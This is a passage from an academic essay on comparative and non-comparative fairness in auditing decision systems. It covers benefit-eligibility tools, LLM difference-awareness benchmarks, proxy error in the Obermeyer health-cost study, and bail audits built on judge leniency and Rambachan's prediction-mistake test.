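Someone who thinks fairness is always comparative can accept nearly all of this. She can agree that the level of error matters but use the word "fairness" only for how error is distributed. Piller defends this usage with the example of a lecturer who marks essays by rolling dice. The students can complain that he ignored their work, but Piller thinks we can call this unjust without calling it unfair. If the lecturer made an exception and marked one essay properly, that student might have a new complaint, because the dice could have given him a better mark. Piller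 concludes that we need some word for the purely comparative wrong.

In his example, whether the lecturer treats the students equally depends on what they have a claim to. If each has a claim to a proper reading of her essay, the lecturer denies it to all of them equally. But if each has a claim to the mark her essay merits, the dice will give some students marks close to it and others marks far from it, so the lecturer hasn't satisfied their claims equally. Even a purely comparative verdict therefore depends on first deciding what each student is due.

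Wintein and Heilmann argue that getting less than one is due is unfair in itself, in a non-comparative sense. When Romeo pays 10 and 30, he does the best he can with his 40, but Abram is still 10 short. They count that as unfair to Abram whatever Benvolio gets. Their theory includes both comparative and non-comparative fairness, and gives priority to satisfying claims like Abram's.

Wintein and Heilmann show why the priority matters with a case in which Romeo has 80, exactly enough to repay the 20 he owes Abram and the 60 he owes Benvolio, but Abram needs his money twice as badly. If this makes Abram's claim twice as strong, strict proportion requires Romeo to satisfy it twice as fully as Benvolio's. Romeo could then pay Abram in full, pay Benvolio only 30, and keep the remaining 30. Wintein and Heilmann think he should obviously pay both men in full.

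So the disagreement is partly about words and partly about what to do. Broome could also tell Romeo to pay both debts, by saying that the duty to satisfy claims outweighs fairness here. He would then agree with Wintein and Heilmann on the decision but describe it differently. But Hertweck and colleagues mention another way to combine level and spread: rule out every system that fails the parity test, then choose whichever remaining system comes closest to the ideal. For the hospital's cancer software, this would favour finding 70% of cases in both men and women over finding 90% in men and 80% in women, while putting patients' claims first would favour the second option. Hertweck and colleagues regard the choice between such priorities as a moral question, and their two-step view doesn't settle it.

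Simons's judge, who gives identical offenders five and ten years when the law allows anything in between, is also difficult for the two-step view. If the ideal is any sentence within the range, both sentences meet it. Hertweck and colleagues require no further tests when a system meets the ideal perfectly, so an auditor following their procedure would stop there. Broome's principle still applies, because the offenders have equal claims to leniency and the judge has treated them unequally. Hertweck and colleagues note that an ideal may allow several distributions, and that someone must then choose one from which to measure departures. An auditor could choose the average of the two sentences, seven and a half years, and both would then depart from it, but she would have found that average by comparing the offenders.

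## What each kind of audit detects and misses

The faults an auditor can find depend on whether she compares groups or checks each decision. Suppose a city uses software to decide who receives a housing benefit, and a thousand people apply from the north of the city and a thousand from the south. We know whether each applicant is legally entitled to the benefit, and we use that entitlement as the reference outcome.

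In an outcome comparison, the auditor calculates each group's approval rate and flags the tool if the lower rate is less than 80% of the higher one. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) describes this test, the four-fifths rule, as a rule of thumb that regulators apply to hiring. In an error-rate comparison, she calculates the share of entitled people the tool approves in each group and flags the tool if the shares differ by more than five percentage points. In a direct check, she compares every decision with the applicant's entitlement and flags the tool if more than 5% of the decisions are wrong.

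Here are six versions of the tool and what each audit would find:

| Version of the tool | Approved (north, south) | Outcome comparison | Error-rate comparison | Direct check | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Income limit stricter than the law's | 150, 150 | Pass | Pass (50%, 50%) | Alarm (15% wrong) | 300 entitled people refused |
| 2. Unequal entitlement, no mistakes | 400, 200 | Alarm (ratio 0.5) | Pass (100%, 100%) | Pass (0%) | Nothing |
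| 3. Unequal entitlement, equal approvals | 300, 300 | Pass | Alarm (75%, 100%) | Alarm (10%) | 100 entitled people refused, 100 others approved |
| 4. Mistakes only in the south | 400, 110 | Alarm (ratio 0.28) | Alarm (100%, 55%) | Pass (4.5%) | 90 entitled people refused |
| 5. Lower payments in the south | 300, 300 | Alarm, if she compares payments | Pass (100%, 100%) | Pass (0%) | 300 people paid less than their northern counterparts |
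| 6. Faulty reference | 400, 100 | Alarm (ratio 0.25) | Pass (100%, 100%) | Pass (0%) | 100 entitled people refused |

### Where approval rates mislead

In the first version, the law entitles people who earn less than £20,000, but the tool uses a limit of £15,000. Each group has 300 entitled people, and the tool refuses half of them because they earn more than its limit. Every comparison between the groups comes out equal. Comparing individuals doesn't reveal the error either, because someone refused with an income of £17,000 can't point to anyone richer whom the tool approved.

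An auditor who compares error rates has to calculate that the tool approves only 50% of entitled people in each group before she can find the gap between the groups. If she reports both rates as well as the gap, the fault is obvious. Overall accuracy reveals less. The tool is right about 85% of applicants, mostly because it refuses all of the 1,400 applicants, out of 2,000, who aren't entitled. Refusing everybody would be right 70% of the time.

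Software can also treat groups equally because it can't do the job. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) found that several AI platforms looked relatively unbiased when screening CVs but couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant experience.

In the second version, 400 northern applicants and 200 southern applicants are entitled, and the tool decides every case correctly. The approval ratio is 0.5, so the outcome comparison raises an alarm about a tool that has made no mistakes. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a formula for how large a gap to expect from any tool whose error rates are the same in both groups:

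gap in approval rates = gap in entitlement rates × |TPR − FPR|

TPR is the share of entitled people the tool approves, and FPR is the share of unentitled people it approves. Here the gap is 20 points × (1 − 0) = 20 points. If the error rates stay equal, the tool can narrow the gap only by becoming worse at distinguishing entitled people from unentitled people.

Suppose the city wants a gap of at most five points. The tool could approve a quarter of the entitled people in each group and nobody else, 100 in the north and 50 in the south, but it would wrongly refuse the other 450. The same paper proves that no tool with equal error rates could meet this limit with fewer than 22.5% of its decisions wrong, so none could do better. The approval ratio would still be 0.5. To raise it to 0.8 while keeping error rates equal and approving everyone entitled, the tool would have to wrongly approve at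 least 525 people. Closing the gap completely would require TPR and FPR to be equal, and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out that this amounts to selecting people at random.

The alarm may still be worth following up. The auditor might ask why only half as many southern applicants are entitled, and find that the law ignores the higher rents they pay. That would be a reason to change the law, but it wouldn't show that the tool had misapplied it.

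In the third version, the city requires equal approval rates, although 400 northerners and 200 southerners are still entitled. The tool approves 300 people in each group, so at best it refuses 100 entitled northerners and approves 100 southerners who don't qualify. The tool passes the outcome comparison despite those 200 mistakes.

### Where the direct check misses a pattern

In the fourth version, the tool wrongly refuses 90 people, all of them southern. They make up 4.5% of all applicants, which is within the 5% tolerance, but 45% of the southerners who are entitled. The auditor has identified all 90 mistakes, but averaging them over 2,000 people obscures the effect on southerners. Telukunta and Nadendla's test avoids this averaging by allowing no mistakes, a standard few organisations could promise to meet. An auditor who allows some mistakes has to check which groups they affect.

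The auditor also has to choose the right error rate. Everyone the tool approves is entitled, so predictive parity holds and the false positive rate is zero in both groups. Among the error measures, only the share of entitled people who are approved reveals the problem. Comparing outcomes also raises an alarm, but it would have done so even if the tool had made no mistakes.

Comparing accuracy between groups would catch this version, since 9% of southern decisions are wrong and no northern ones are. But it would miss the problem if the tool also approved 90 northerners who weren't entitled. Each group would then have a 9% error rate, although the northern errors give people money and the southern ones deny it. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) describes a medical tool that is 85% accurate in each of three groups, but whose errors are unnecessary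 referrals in one group and life-threatening misdiagnoses in another.

The fifth version makes no mistakes about who is entitled. The law lets the city pay each entitled household between £400 and £600 a month, and the tool pays every entitled household in the north £600 and every one in the south £400. Each payment is lawful, so the auditor finds no errors when she checks them directly and has none to compare between the groups. She can find the pattern only by comparing payments, and could easily miss it if she looked only at approvals. She would also have to confirm that the two groups have similar needs, since different needs might justify different payments.

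An auditor who tolerated errors of up to £100 could miss the same pattern even if the law set the payment at exactly £500.

### Where the reference is wrong

In the last version, 400 northerners and 200 southerners are entitled to the benefit, but the auditor's reference lists only 100 of those southerners as entitled, perhaps because the city's records show income that the other 100 never received. The tool uses the same records and matches the reference in every case, so it passes both the direct check and the error-rate comparison even though it refuses half of the entitled southerners.

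The approval ratio of 0.25 is a warning sign, but an auditor who trusts the records will dismiss it because they seem to show that far fewer southerners qualify. From the approval rates and the records alone, she can't distinguish this tool from one that decides every case correctly in a city where only 100 southerners qualify. She would need other evidence, such as interviews with a sample of the people the tool refused.

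Several experiments show that changing the reference used to judge a system's output can change an audit's result. *False Confidence* (2026) tested software that outlines the bones of the neck in medical images. None of 63 tests showed a statistically significant difference between groups when the software's outlines were compared with experts' outlines, but 11 did when the same outlines were compared with another model's. All 11 differences were between age groups.

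A faulty reference can also make a growing gap between groups look smaller. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the reference outlines for a set of celebrity photographs. When the level of corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap seemed to shrink from 11.4% to 10.0% against the corrupted outlines, but it grew from 5.5% to 17.0% against the clean ones. In hiring, *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) found that a common correction seemed to achieve parity on ordinary measures, but a proper measurement showed that a disparity of about 10% remained.

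### Questions that call for different answers

The false alarm about the faultless tool came from assuming that both groups should be approved at the same rate. Many tests of language models are based on a similar assumption. Researchers change the group named in a question and treat any change in the answer as bias. These tests compare outcomes, and a model that always ignores group membership will pass them.

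Ignoring group membership sometimes gives the wrong answer. American law, for example, has applied the military draft to men but not to women. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 earlier fairness tests for language models and found that 32 of them rewarded treating groups identically. The paper introduced eight sets of 2,000 questions each, in which half the questions call for distinguishing between groups and half call for treating them the same.

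Four of the sets concern facts, including the law. One question describes a clothing shop that forbids employees to wear anything on their heads, and asks whether the shop may refuse to allow a baseball cap, a hijab, or neither at an interview. The right answer is the cap, because American employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice. The other four concern values, such as whether it is more harmful to assume that a Muslim is a terrorist than to assume that an atheist is.

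Wang and her co-authors score each model in two ways. *Difference awareness* is the share of the different-treatment questions that it answers correctly. *Contextual awareness* shows whether it also knows when to leave groups alone:

contextual awareness = A / (A + W)

A is the number of different-treatment questions the model gets right, and W is the number of times it singles out a group when it should treat both groups the same. A model that always singled out a group, and picked the right one whenever there was one, would score 1 for difference awareness but 0.5 for contextual awareness. Guessing scores about a third on both.

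In tests of ten models in late 2024, Google's Gemma-2 9b and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored between 0.95 and 1 on two popular older tests, but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to avoid bias usually made difference awareness worse, even on questions of fact. For example, a model might correctly say that women are overrepresented in an occupation, then deny it after being told to avoid bias.

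These new tests are direct checks, because each question has an answer key. The key is hard to dispute when it records a fact, such as who was subject to the draft, but much easier when it concerns values. In one set, the correct answer is that Black Americans should get extra help to enter well-paid occupations where they are underrepresented. Someone who opposes affirmative action would mark those questions differently. Wang and her co-authors accept this and advise users to choose the sets that fit their values instead of averaging all eight.

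Newer models still have difficulty with the questions about values. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and required single-letter answers. The researchers also asked the models to reconsider, using three follow-up prompts, one of which only repeated the question. On average, the follow-ups lowered difference awareness in 33 of the 40 combinations of model and question set.

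Zhang and colleagues suspect that models fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They therefore split the task in two, so that a model first decides whether group membership matters and then answers the question. These are the results for GPT-5.6 Luna:

| Subject of the questions | Difference awareness, asked once | After follow-up prompts | In two steps | Accuracy on all questions, asked once | In two steps |
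|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful assumptions | 17% | 1% | 42% | 57% | 69% |
| Offensive phrases | 27% | 12% | 44% | 60% | 69% |
| Affirmative action | 77% | 25% | 90% | 60% | 52% |
| Cultural appropriation | 40% | 12% | 56% | 68% | 61% |

The two-step method raised difference awareness on every subject, but it lowered overall accuracy on the last two. On affirmative action, the model classified group membership as relevant in 97% of the questions, when it was relevant in only half, and this largely explains why it got more of the different-treatment questions right. When the researchers supplied the correct answer to the first step, overall accuracy rose to 86% on affirmative action and 82% on cultural appropriation. The rise is partly due to the hint giving away the answer to every equal-treatment question, but it still suggests that much of the difficulty lies in recognising when groups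 should be treated differently.

Some models make the opposite mistake from the start, seeing a need to distinguish between groups when equal treatment is right. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked Llama-3-8B only whether each question called for recognising a difference between groups. The model answered yes to 88.6% of the questions, when yes was correct for 50.2%, and it was right on 11.3% of the equal-treatment questions. An audit that included only questions where the correct answer was yes would have missed this.

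The scores also depend heavily on wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026) tested Gemma 2 9B on the affirmative-action questions with 22 combinations of prompts, and the model's difference awareness ranged from 0.02 to 0.83. A score from one prompt is therefore weak evidence of how the model will behave in use.

An auditor can keep the convenience of comparing answers by first sorting the questions. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender they mention, and labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They required equally good answers only for pairs where it shouldn't. Labelling the pairs takes less knowledge than writing an answer key, because someone can know that a patient's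 race is irrelevant to a question without knowing the best answer.

The paper also found that its AI grading model gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described the person as white or male. To avoid this, one of the paper's methods grades both answers as replies to the same prompt, after changing words such as "she" and "he" to match.

### Verdicts close to the limit

A pass-or-fail verdict can also depend on chance. Suppose the benefits tool approves 80% of entitled people from each part of the city in the long run. If the auditor samples 400 entitled northerners and 200 entitled southerners, she will still measure a gap of more than five percentage points about 15% of the time.

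Small samples also make gaps look larger on average. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, describe a model that selects exactly half of each group. An auditor who samples 500 people from one group and 2,000 from the other will measure a gap of about two percentage points on average, because she records only the size of the gap and chance differences in opposite directions don't cancel out.

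Zhang and Chu found that changing only how computers run a model can change an audit's verdict. In one test, the language model Mistral Small 3.2 predicted which of 20,000 people had jobs. With precise arithmetic, its selection rates for men and women differed by 5.67 percentage points, so it failed a limit of five. With a less precise format that companies commonly use to save computing power, the gap was 4.17 points, so it passed.

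The less precise version wasn't necessarily fairer. It selected 54% of people instead of 45%. When it was limited to 45%, the gap rose to 5.41 points and it failed again.

Most of the verdicts that changed were already uncertain because of sampling error. For each gap, Zhang and Chu calculated a 95% sampling interval, which estimates how much the figure might vary between samples. For a smaller language model and two conventional models, the interval included the five-point limit in 17 of 60 verdicts. Less precise configurations changed six of those 17 and none of the other 43. For Mistral Small 3.2, they changed two of the five verdicts whose interval included the limit and none of the other 15. An exploratory test with a different cut-off produced one exception. No verdict under the four-fifths rule changed in any configuration.

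An auditor can deal with much of this by reporting the interval and calling the result unsettled if it includes the limit. But the method of calculating the interval also matters. Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 audits of whether updating a model had changed the gap between groups. Switching from one standard method to another on the same data raised the number of correct firm conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43, so the share of firm conclusions that were wrong rose from about 4% to 10%. In 13 of the wrong ones, the auditor would have reported that the gap had shrunk when it hadn't.

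Verdicts about groups can remain the same even when decisions about individuals change. Running Mistral Small 3.2 in the less precise format changed 3,059 of its 89,133 decisions across four tasks, although most group verdicts stayed the same. An auditor who checks individual decisions therefore needs to test the configuration the organisation uses.

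## Where reference outcomes come from and how they mislead

A tool that makes the same mistakes as its reference will pass any check against that reference, as the benefits tool did with the city's faulty records. How far an auditor can trust a reference outcome depends on where it came from. She can use a record of what later happened, such as whether a borrower repaid, or a written rule, such as the income limit in a benefits law. She can also ask people to judge each case, but this has its own problems.

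### When the record measures something else

A recorded outcome saves the auditor from judging each person herself. But the record often measures only a stand-in for what she cares about, such as arrests instead of crimes, and the resulting mistakes are called proxy error. If the stand-in is equally inaccurate for every group, it may not distort a comparison between them much. Proxy error is more dangerous when people who are alike in what matters have different records depending on their group.

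The best-known example comes from American health care, where hospitals use software to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give them extra nursing and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital. The study used the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015, along with their insurance claims, diagnoses and test results. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of scores for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

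The tool didn't use race. It used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year, on the theory that the sickest patients cost the most. The researchers checked the scores against actual costs and then against actual health:

| Reference outcome | Patients compared | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | Median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
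| Cost of care | Top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions | 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The tool treats Black and white patients about equally when the reference is cost, since patients with the same score go on to cost about the same. It is biased when the reference is health, because Black patients have to be sicker than white patients to get the same score. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results showed the same pattern.

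Both findings are correct because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, less trust in doctors and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the cause, predicting costs more accurately wouldn't have removed the bias, because costs understate how ill Black patients are.

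To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated swapping healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models in the same way to predict different outcomes. In the highest-scoring 3% of patients, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The choice of outcome made less difference to how well the models found expensive patients. The group chosen by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all spending, and the group chosen by the chronic-conditions model for 12.1%.

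According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure.

Chronic conditions are a better reference than cost, but they are still a stand-in. A condition appears in the records only after someone diagnoses it, and the Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9) despite being sicker. If they also had more undiagnosed illness, the true bias was larger than the study found. The programme was also meant to help the patients who would benefit most, and hospitals assume that those are the sickest.

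Standard checks on data quality don't catch this kind of error. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional evaluation as a reliable, well-measured outcome. An auditor can find the error only by checking whether people who are alike on a second measure, closer to the programme's purpose, have different records.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

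Even an accurate record can be incomplete, because the decision under audit often determines whether there is an outcome to record. For example, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

Suppose a bank approves 60 of 100 women and 54 of them repay. An auditor can check predictive parity because she can see that 90% of the approved women repaid. To check equal opportunity, she needs to know how many of all 100 women would have repaid. That number could be anything from 54, if all 40 refused women would have defaulted, to 94, if none would. So the bank approved between 57% and 100% of the women who would have repaid, a range too wide to be useful.

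In bail cases, court attendance records can be misleading. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that detained defendants in practice always appear in court, because the jail brings them. An auditor who took these records at face value would conclude that every detention had been unnecessary.

She can't assume that detained defendants would have behaved like the released ones, either. Judges try to release the safer defendants, and they may rely on things that aren't in the data, such as how someone behaved at the hearing. So, as *Man and machine* (2026) explains, the detained and released defendants are not random samples of the same population, even if their files look alike.

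### Learning from lenient judges

One way to fill the gap relies on some judges releasing far more defendants than others. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) uses this variation in 595,186 cases that 268 New York City judges heard between 2008 and 2013. The courts rotate judges through shifts, so defendants arrested at the same time and place are assigned to judges almost at random.

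If one judge released everybody, her cases would show what all her defendants do when released. Since courts assign cases almost randomly, the result would hold for the other judges' defendants too. No judge is that lenient, but some come fairly close. For each judge, the researchers calculated the share of defendants she released and the share of those who then missed court or were arrested again ("misconduct"). They did this separately for Black and white defendants, fitted a curve through the results, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. By their most cautious estimate, 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would commit misconduct if judges released everyone.

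With those two figures, an auditor can work out how often judges release people who would behave the same way. The method does this judge by judge, but the citywide figures show how it works:

| For every 1,000 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 563 | 464 |
| Released, then misconduct | 204 | 231 |
| Would commit no misconduct if released (estimate) | 654 | 564 |
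| Would commit misconduct if released (estimate) | 346 | 436 |
| Share released of those who would commit none | 86% | 82% |
| Share released of those who would commit some | 59% | 53% |

Judges released white defendants more often in both of the last two rows. To combine the gaps, let m be the share of all defendants who would commit misconduct, here about 39%:

unwarranted gap = (1 − m) × gap among those who would commit none + m × gap among those who would commit some

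The unwarranted gap is about 4.7 percentage points, out of a raw gap in release rates of 7.2 points. After accounting for differences between courts and times, Arnold and colleagues put it at 4.2 points out of 6.8, so about three-fifths of the difference in release rates remains between defendants who would have behaved the same way. They estimate that 87% of the judges favoured white defendants in this sense.

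This gap shrank by 17% when the researchers adjusted for criminal history, type of charge and other details in the defendants' files, as well as for potential misconduct. This suggests that judges relied partly on details that worked against Black defendants who posed no greater risk than white ones.

Extending the curve is the least certain step, since no judge releases everyone. Two simpler curves gave a larger gap of 5.4 points. Without any curve, the gap must lie between four and seven points based on data from judges with a 90% release rate, and between two and nine based on data from judges with an 80% release rate. The method also assumes that the choice of bail judge affects misconduct only through the release decision, which is plausible because bail judges handle nothing else in the case.

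Filling in the missing outcomes does not remove proxy error. If police are quicker to arrest Black defendants than white defendants who do the same things, arrest records exaggerate Black defendants' misconduct, and the method underestimates discrimination. Arnold and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend less on the police.

The method can also be used to audit software. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) found that an algorithm trained on bail data recommended releasing white defendants at a rate eight percentage points higher than Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), they used judge assignment to build algorithms that didn't have this gap and predicted more accurately.

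But the method recovers reference outcomes only for groups. The table implies that judges detained 91 of every 1,000 white defendants and 100 of every 1,000 Black defendants who would have committed no misconduct. It can't identify any of them. The auditor can therefore compare error rates, but she can't determine whether the judge should have released a particular detained defendant.

### Checking judges against the evidence they had

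Judging a decision by what a defendant would have done is also somewhat harsh, because no judge can know that. An auditor might instead ask whether a judge's decisions make sense given the evidence she had. This is difficult because the auditor doesn't know how the judge weighs an unnecessary detention against a missed court date, or what she learned in the courtroom.

Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, shows that we can't tell from a judge's decisions whether the judge predicts risk accurately unless we make further assumptions. A judge who jails low-risk defendants and frees high-risk ones might have private information about them, or might care more about detaining some kinds of people. If any fact about a defendant may affect how much the judge minds detaining him, or if detained defendants could have done anything had they been released, then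 every pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions.

His solution is to limit which facts may affect the judge's priorities. In one version, a judge may be harsher or more lenient depending on a defendant's race and age, but everything else in the file, such as past missed court dates, may matter only as evidence of whether he will appear. (Allowing for race doesn't mean approving of it. The aim is to see whether even a prejudiced judge is predicting accurately.)

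Among defendants of the same race and age group, an accurate judge then has a single cut-off. She releases people whose risk is below it and detains people whose risk is above it, using whatever she knows. It follows that no group of defendants she releases should miss court more often than any group she detains would have. If x and y are any two levels of risk predicted from the file,

rate of missed court among those released at level x ≤ rate among those detained at level y, had she released them

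A judge misranks defendants if the high-risk defendants she releases miss court at a higher rate than the low-risk defendants she detains would have. The rate for detained defendants is unobserved, but lenient judges' decisions can be used to calculate an upper limit. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 low-risk defendants and releases 70, of whom seven miss court. A lenient judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 90, of whom nine miss court. If the ten detained by the lenient judge would all have missed court, the total would be 19 in 100. Because the two groups are similar, at most 19 of the strict judge's 100 defendants would have missed court if all had been released. Seven of those 19 are among the people she released, so at most 12 of the 30 she detained would have missed court, or 40%. If half of the high-risk defendants she releases miss court, she has misranked defendants, and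 no private information or single cut-off can explain it.

Rambachan tested the 25 New York judges who heard the most cases between 2008 and 2013. He trained a model on defendants whom other judges had released and used it to sort each judge's defendants into ten levels of risk. The share of judges who misranked defendants depended on which facts could affect their priorities:

| Facts that may affect a judge's priorities | Judges who misranked | After correcting for repeated testing |
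|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction matters because testing 25 judges will produce some false alarms by chance. His main estimate is that at least five of the 25 judges (20%) make systematic prediction mistakes. These judges responded too little to the difference in risk between the safest and riskiest defendants.

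Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) stress in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* that the test can't separate bad predictions from unusual priorities. A single parent might be more likely to miss court because of childcare, and a judge might also be more reluctant to jail her. If the records don't mention her children, the judge may seem to misjudge the risk despite having understood it. New York also changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the estimate may not describe its judges today.

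At least 64% of the judges failed the test when the outcome included new arrests as well as missed court dates. But I put less weight on this figure, because New York law required judges to consider only whether defendants would appear in court. A judge who followed the law wouldn't have been trying to predict arrests.

The test resembles Ben-David and colleagues' merit order, except that it compares groups of defendants and measures merit by outcomes. It can show that a judge's decisions are inconsistent, but not whether she should have released more of the low-risk defendants or fewer of the high-risk ones. Rambachan estimated that using software instead of these judges to decide only the cases of the safest and riskiest defendants would do at least as well as the judges did. Using it for all cases could do worse, depending on how harmful one thinks unnecessary detention is.

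### Written rules

A written rule avoids the problem of missing outcomes because an auditor can apply it to the people a system refused as easily as to those it approved. If the law grants a benefit to everyone who earns less than £20,000, the auditor doesn't need to know what an applicant would have done with the money. She can conclude that a particular applicant was entitled to the benefit and didn't get it, a conclusion the judge-assignment method doesn't allow.

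She still needs accurate facts to apply the rule to. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) summarised the decisions of judges in Harris County, Texas, as sets of simple conditions. Depending on the judge, between 2% and 33% of cases didn't fit. The researchers read the hearing records and forms for a sample of these cases and found an explanation every time: a data-entry or form error, charges outside the county that the data set omitted, or a detail the judge mentioned that was missing from the data. An auditor working from the data alone could easily have counted those decisions as mistakes.

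Many rules also leave the outcome open. New York's bail law based bail decisions on the risk that a defendant wouldn't appear, but it didn't specify how much risk was too much. An auditor could use the law to object to a judge who jailed someone for being dangerous, but not to show that a defendant with a 30% risk of missing court should have gone free. If she picked a cut-off, say 25%, the reference outcome would depend partly on her own judgement, although it might appear to come from the law.

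Such a law can still help her choose which recorded outcome to use. American discrimination law offers similar guidance. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even without intent to discriminate, unless the decision-maker has a legitimate justification. For employers, the Supreme Court has required that the justification relate to job performance. In lending, regulators usually look to measurable aims such as cost and profitability. Arnold and colleagues follow this reasoning when they compare defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

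Finally, the rule itself may be unjust. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high school diploma for promotion. It applied the requirement equally to Black and white employees, but far fewer Black employees qualified. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court found that the diploma had little or nothing to do with how well people did the job, and held the requirement unlawful. An auditor who used the company's rule as her reference might have found every promotion decision correct.

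### Whether comparing groups gets round a bad reference

*Griggs* gives defenders of comparative fairness a strong argument. If a reference outcome has discrimination built into it, an auditor who checks each person against it will certify the discrimination as correct. Comparing how many people in each group were promoted would have immediately signaled a problem.

The argument works for some comparisons and not others. Suppose a company has 100 white and 100 Black workers, and 80 in each group could do a senior job. Only 60 of the white workers and 20 of the Black workers have diplomas. Everyone with a diploma could do the job, and the company promotes all of them.

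| Audit | Reference outcome | White | Black | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome comparison | None | 60% promoted | 20% promoted | Alarm |
| Equal opportunity | Diploma rule | 100% of those eligible | 100% of those eligible | Pass |
| Direct check | Diploma rule | 0 errors | 0 errors | Pass |
| Equal opportunity | Ability to do the job | 75% of those able | 25% of those able | Alarm |
| Direct check | Ability to do the job | 20 errors | 60 errors | Alarm |

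Equal opportunity misses the discrimination when the diploma rule is its reference, just as the direct check does. In the health programme, the check that made the tool look fair also compared Black and white patients, with cost as the reference. Auditors who distrust the available references therefore have a reason to prefer outcome comparisons, but not error-rate comparisons.

Outcome comparisons can also fail badly. Black patients made up about 12% of the patient records in the hospital study but 17.7% of the patients whom the tool automatically identified for extra care, so it selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of white patients. An auditor who looked only at selection rates might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients. She would have needed to know how ill the patients were to see that even this rate was too low.

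In *Griggs*, the gap in promotion rates gave the Supreme Court a reason to examine the diploma rule, but the Court also had to ask whether a diploma showed that someone could do the job. If diplomas had shown this, the rule might have been lawful despite the same gap.

Researchers have begun to look for faulty reference outcomes before anyone builds a tool on them. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method based on how readily a program can learn each possible outcome for each group. The researchers tested it on the health-cost problem with 1,024 patient records, about 3% of those available, and three candidate outcomes: total cost, avoidable cost and active chronic conditions. They report that this small sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three. However, the method only compares the outcomes it is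 given, so someone still had to propose measuring illness instead of cost.

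## Human judgement as the reference outcome

A reviewer can judge a loan applicant from her file even if the bank refused her and there is no record of whether she would have repaid. The reviewer can also notice when a rule is unjust. But people have prejudices and disagree with one another, so anyone who uses their judgements as reference outcomes has to decide whose to trust.

### Vetting the auditor

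Telukunta and Nadendla propose comparing a new auditor with a benchmark, such as a trained expert or a piece of software, whose biases somebody has already measured. Suppose the benchmark gives similar people outcomes at most δ apart, and we want an auditor who keeps similar people within δ′. We can accept her if her judgements always stay within ε of the benchmark's, where

ε < (δ′ − δ) / 2

This is their result about systems close to a fair auditor, with the auditor in the system's place. Suppose the benchmark's risk scores for similar defendants differ by at most one point, and we accept a difference of up to six. Then ε must be below 2.5, so on a whole-number scale the auditor may differ from the benchmark by up to two points on each file. If the benchmark gives two similar defendants 3 and 4, the auditor could give them 1 and 6, a difference of five, which is within our limit.

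The rule can reject good auditors. An auditor who scores every defendant three points higher than the benchmark treats similar people as consistently as the benchmark does, but the rule rejects her. It also rejects an auditor who departs from the benchmark because she has noticed a serious mistake in it.

The rule is also hard to apply, because the auditor only says whether each of the benchmark's outcomes is fair. Her approval may reflect a high tolerance rather than close agreement, and we would have to ask for her own scores to find out.

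The benchmark also needs vetting, and vetting it against another benchmark leads to a regress. Telukunta and Nadendla stop the regress by assuming that someone has assessed the benchmark's biases with the usual comparative measures. But a judge who refuses parole to everyone has δ = 0 and so would pass a test of individual fairness perfectly. Such vetting can screen out inconsistent auditors, but it can't establish that the remaining ones know what people are due.

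### Inferring a hidden judgement

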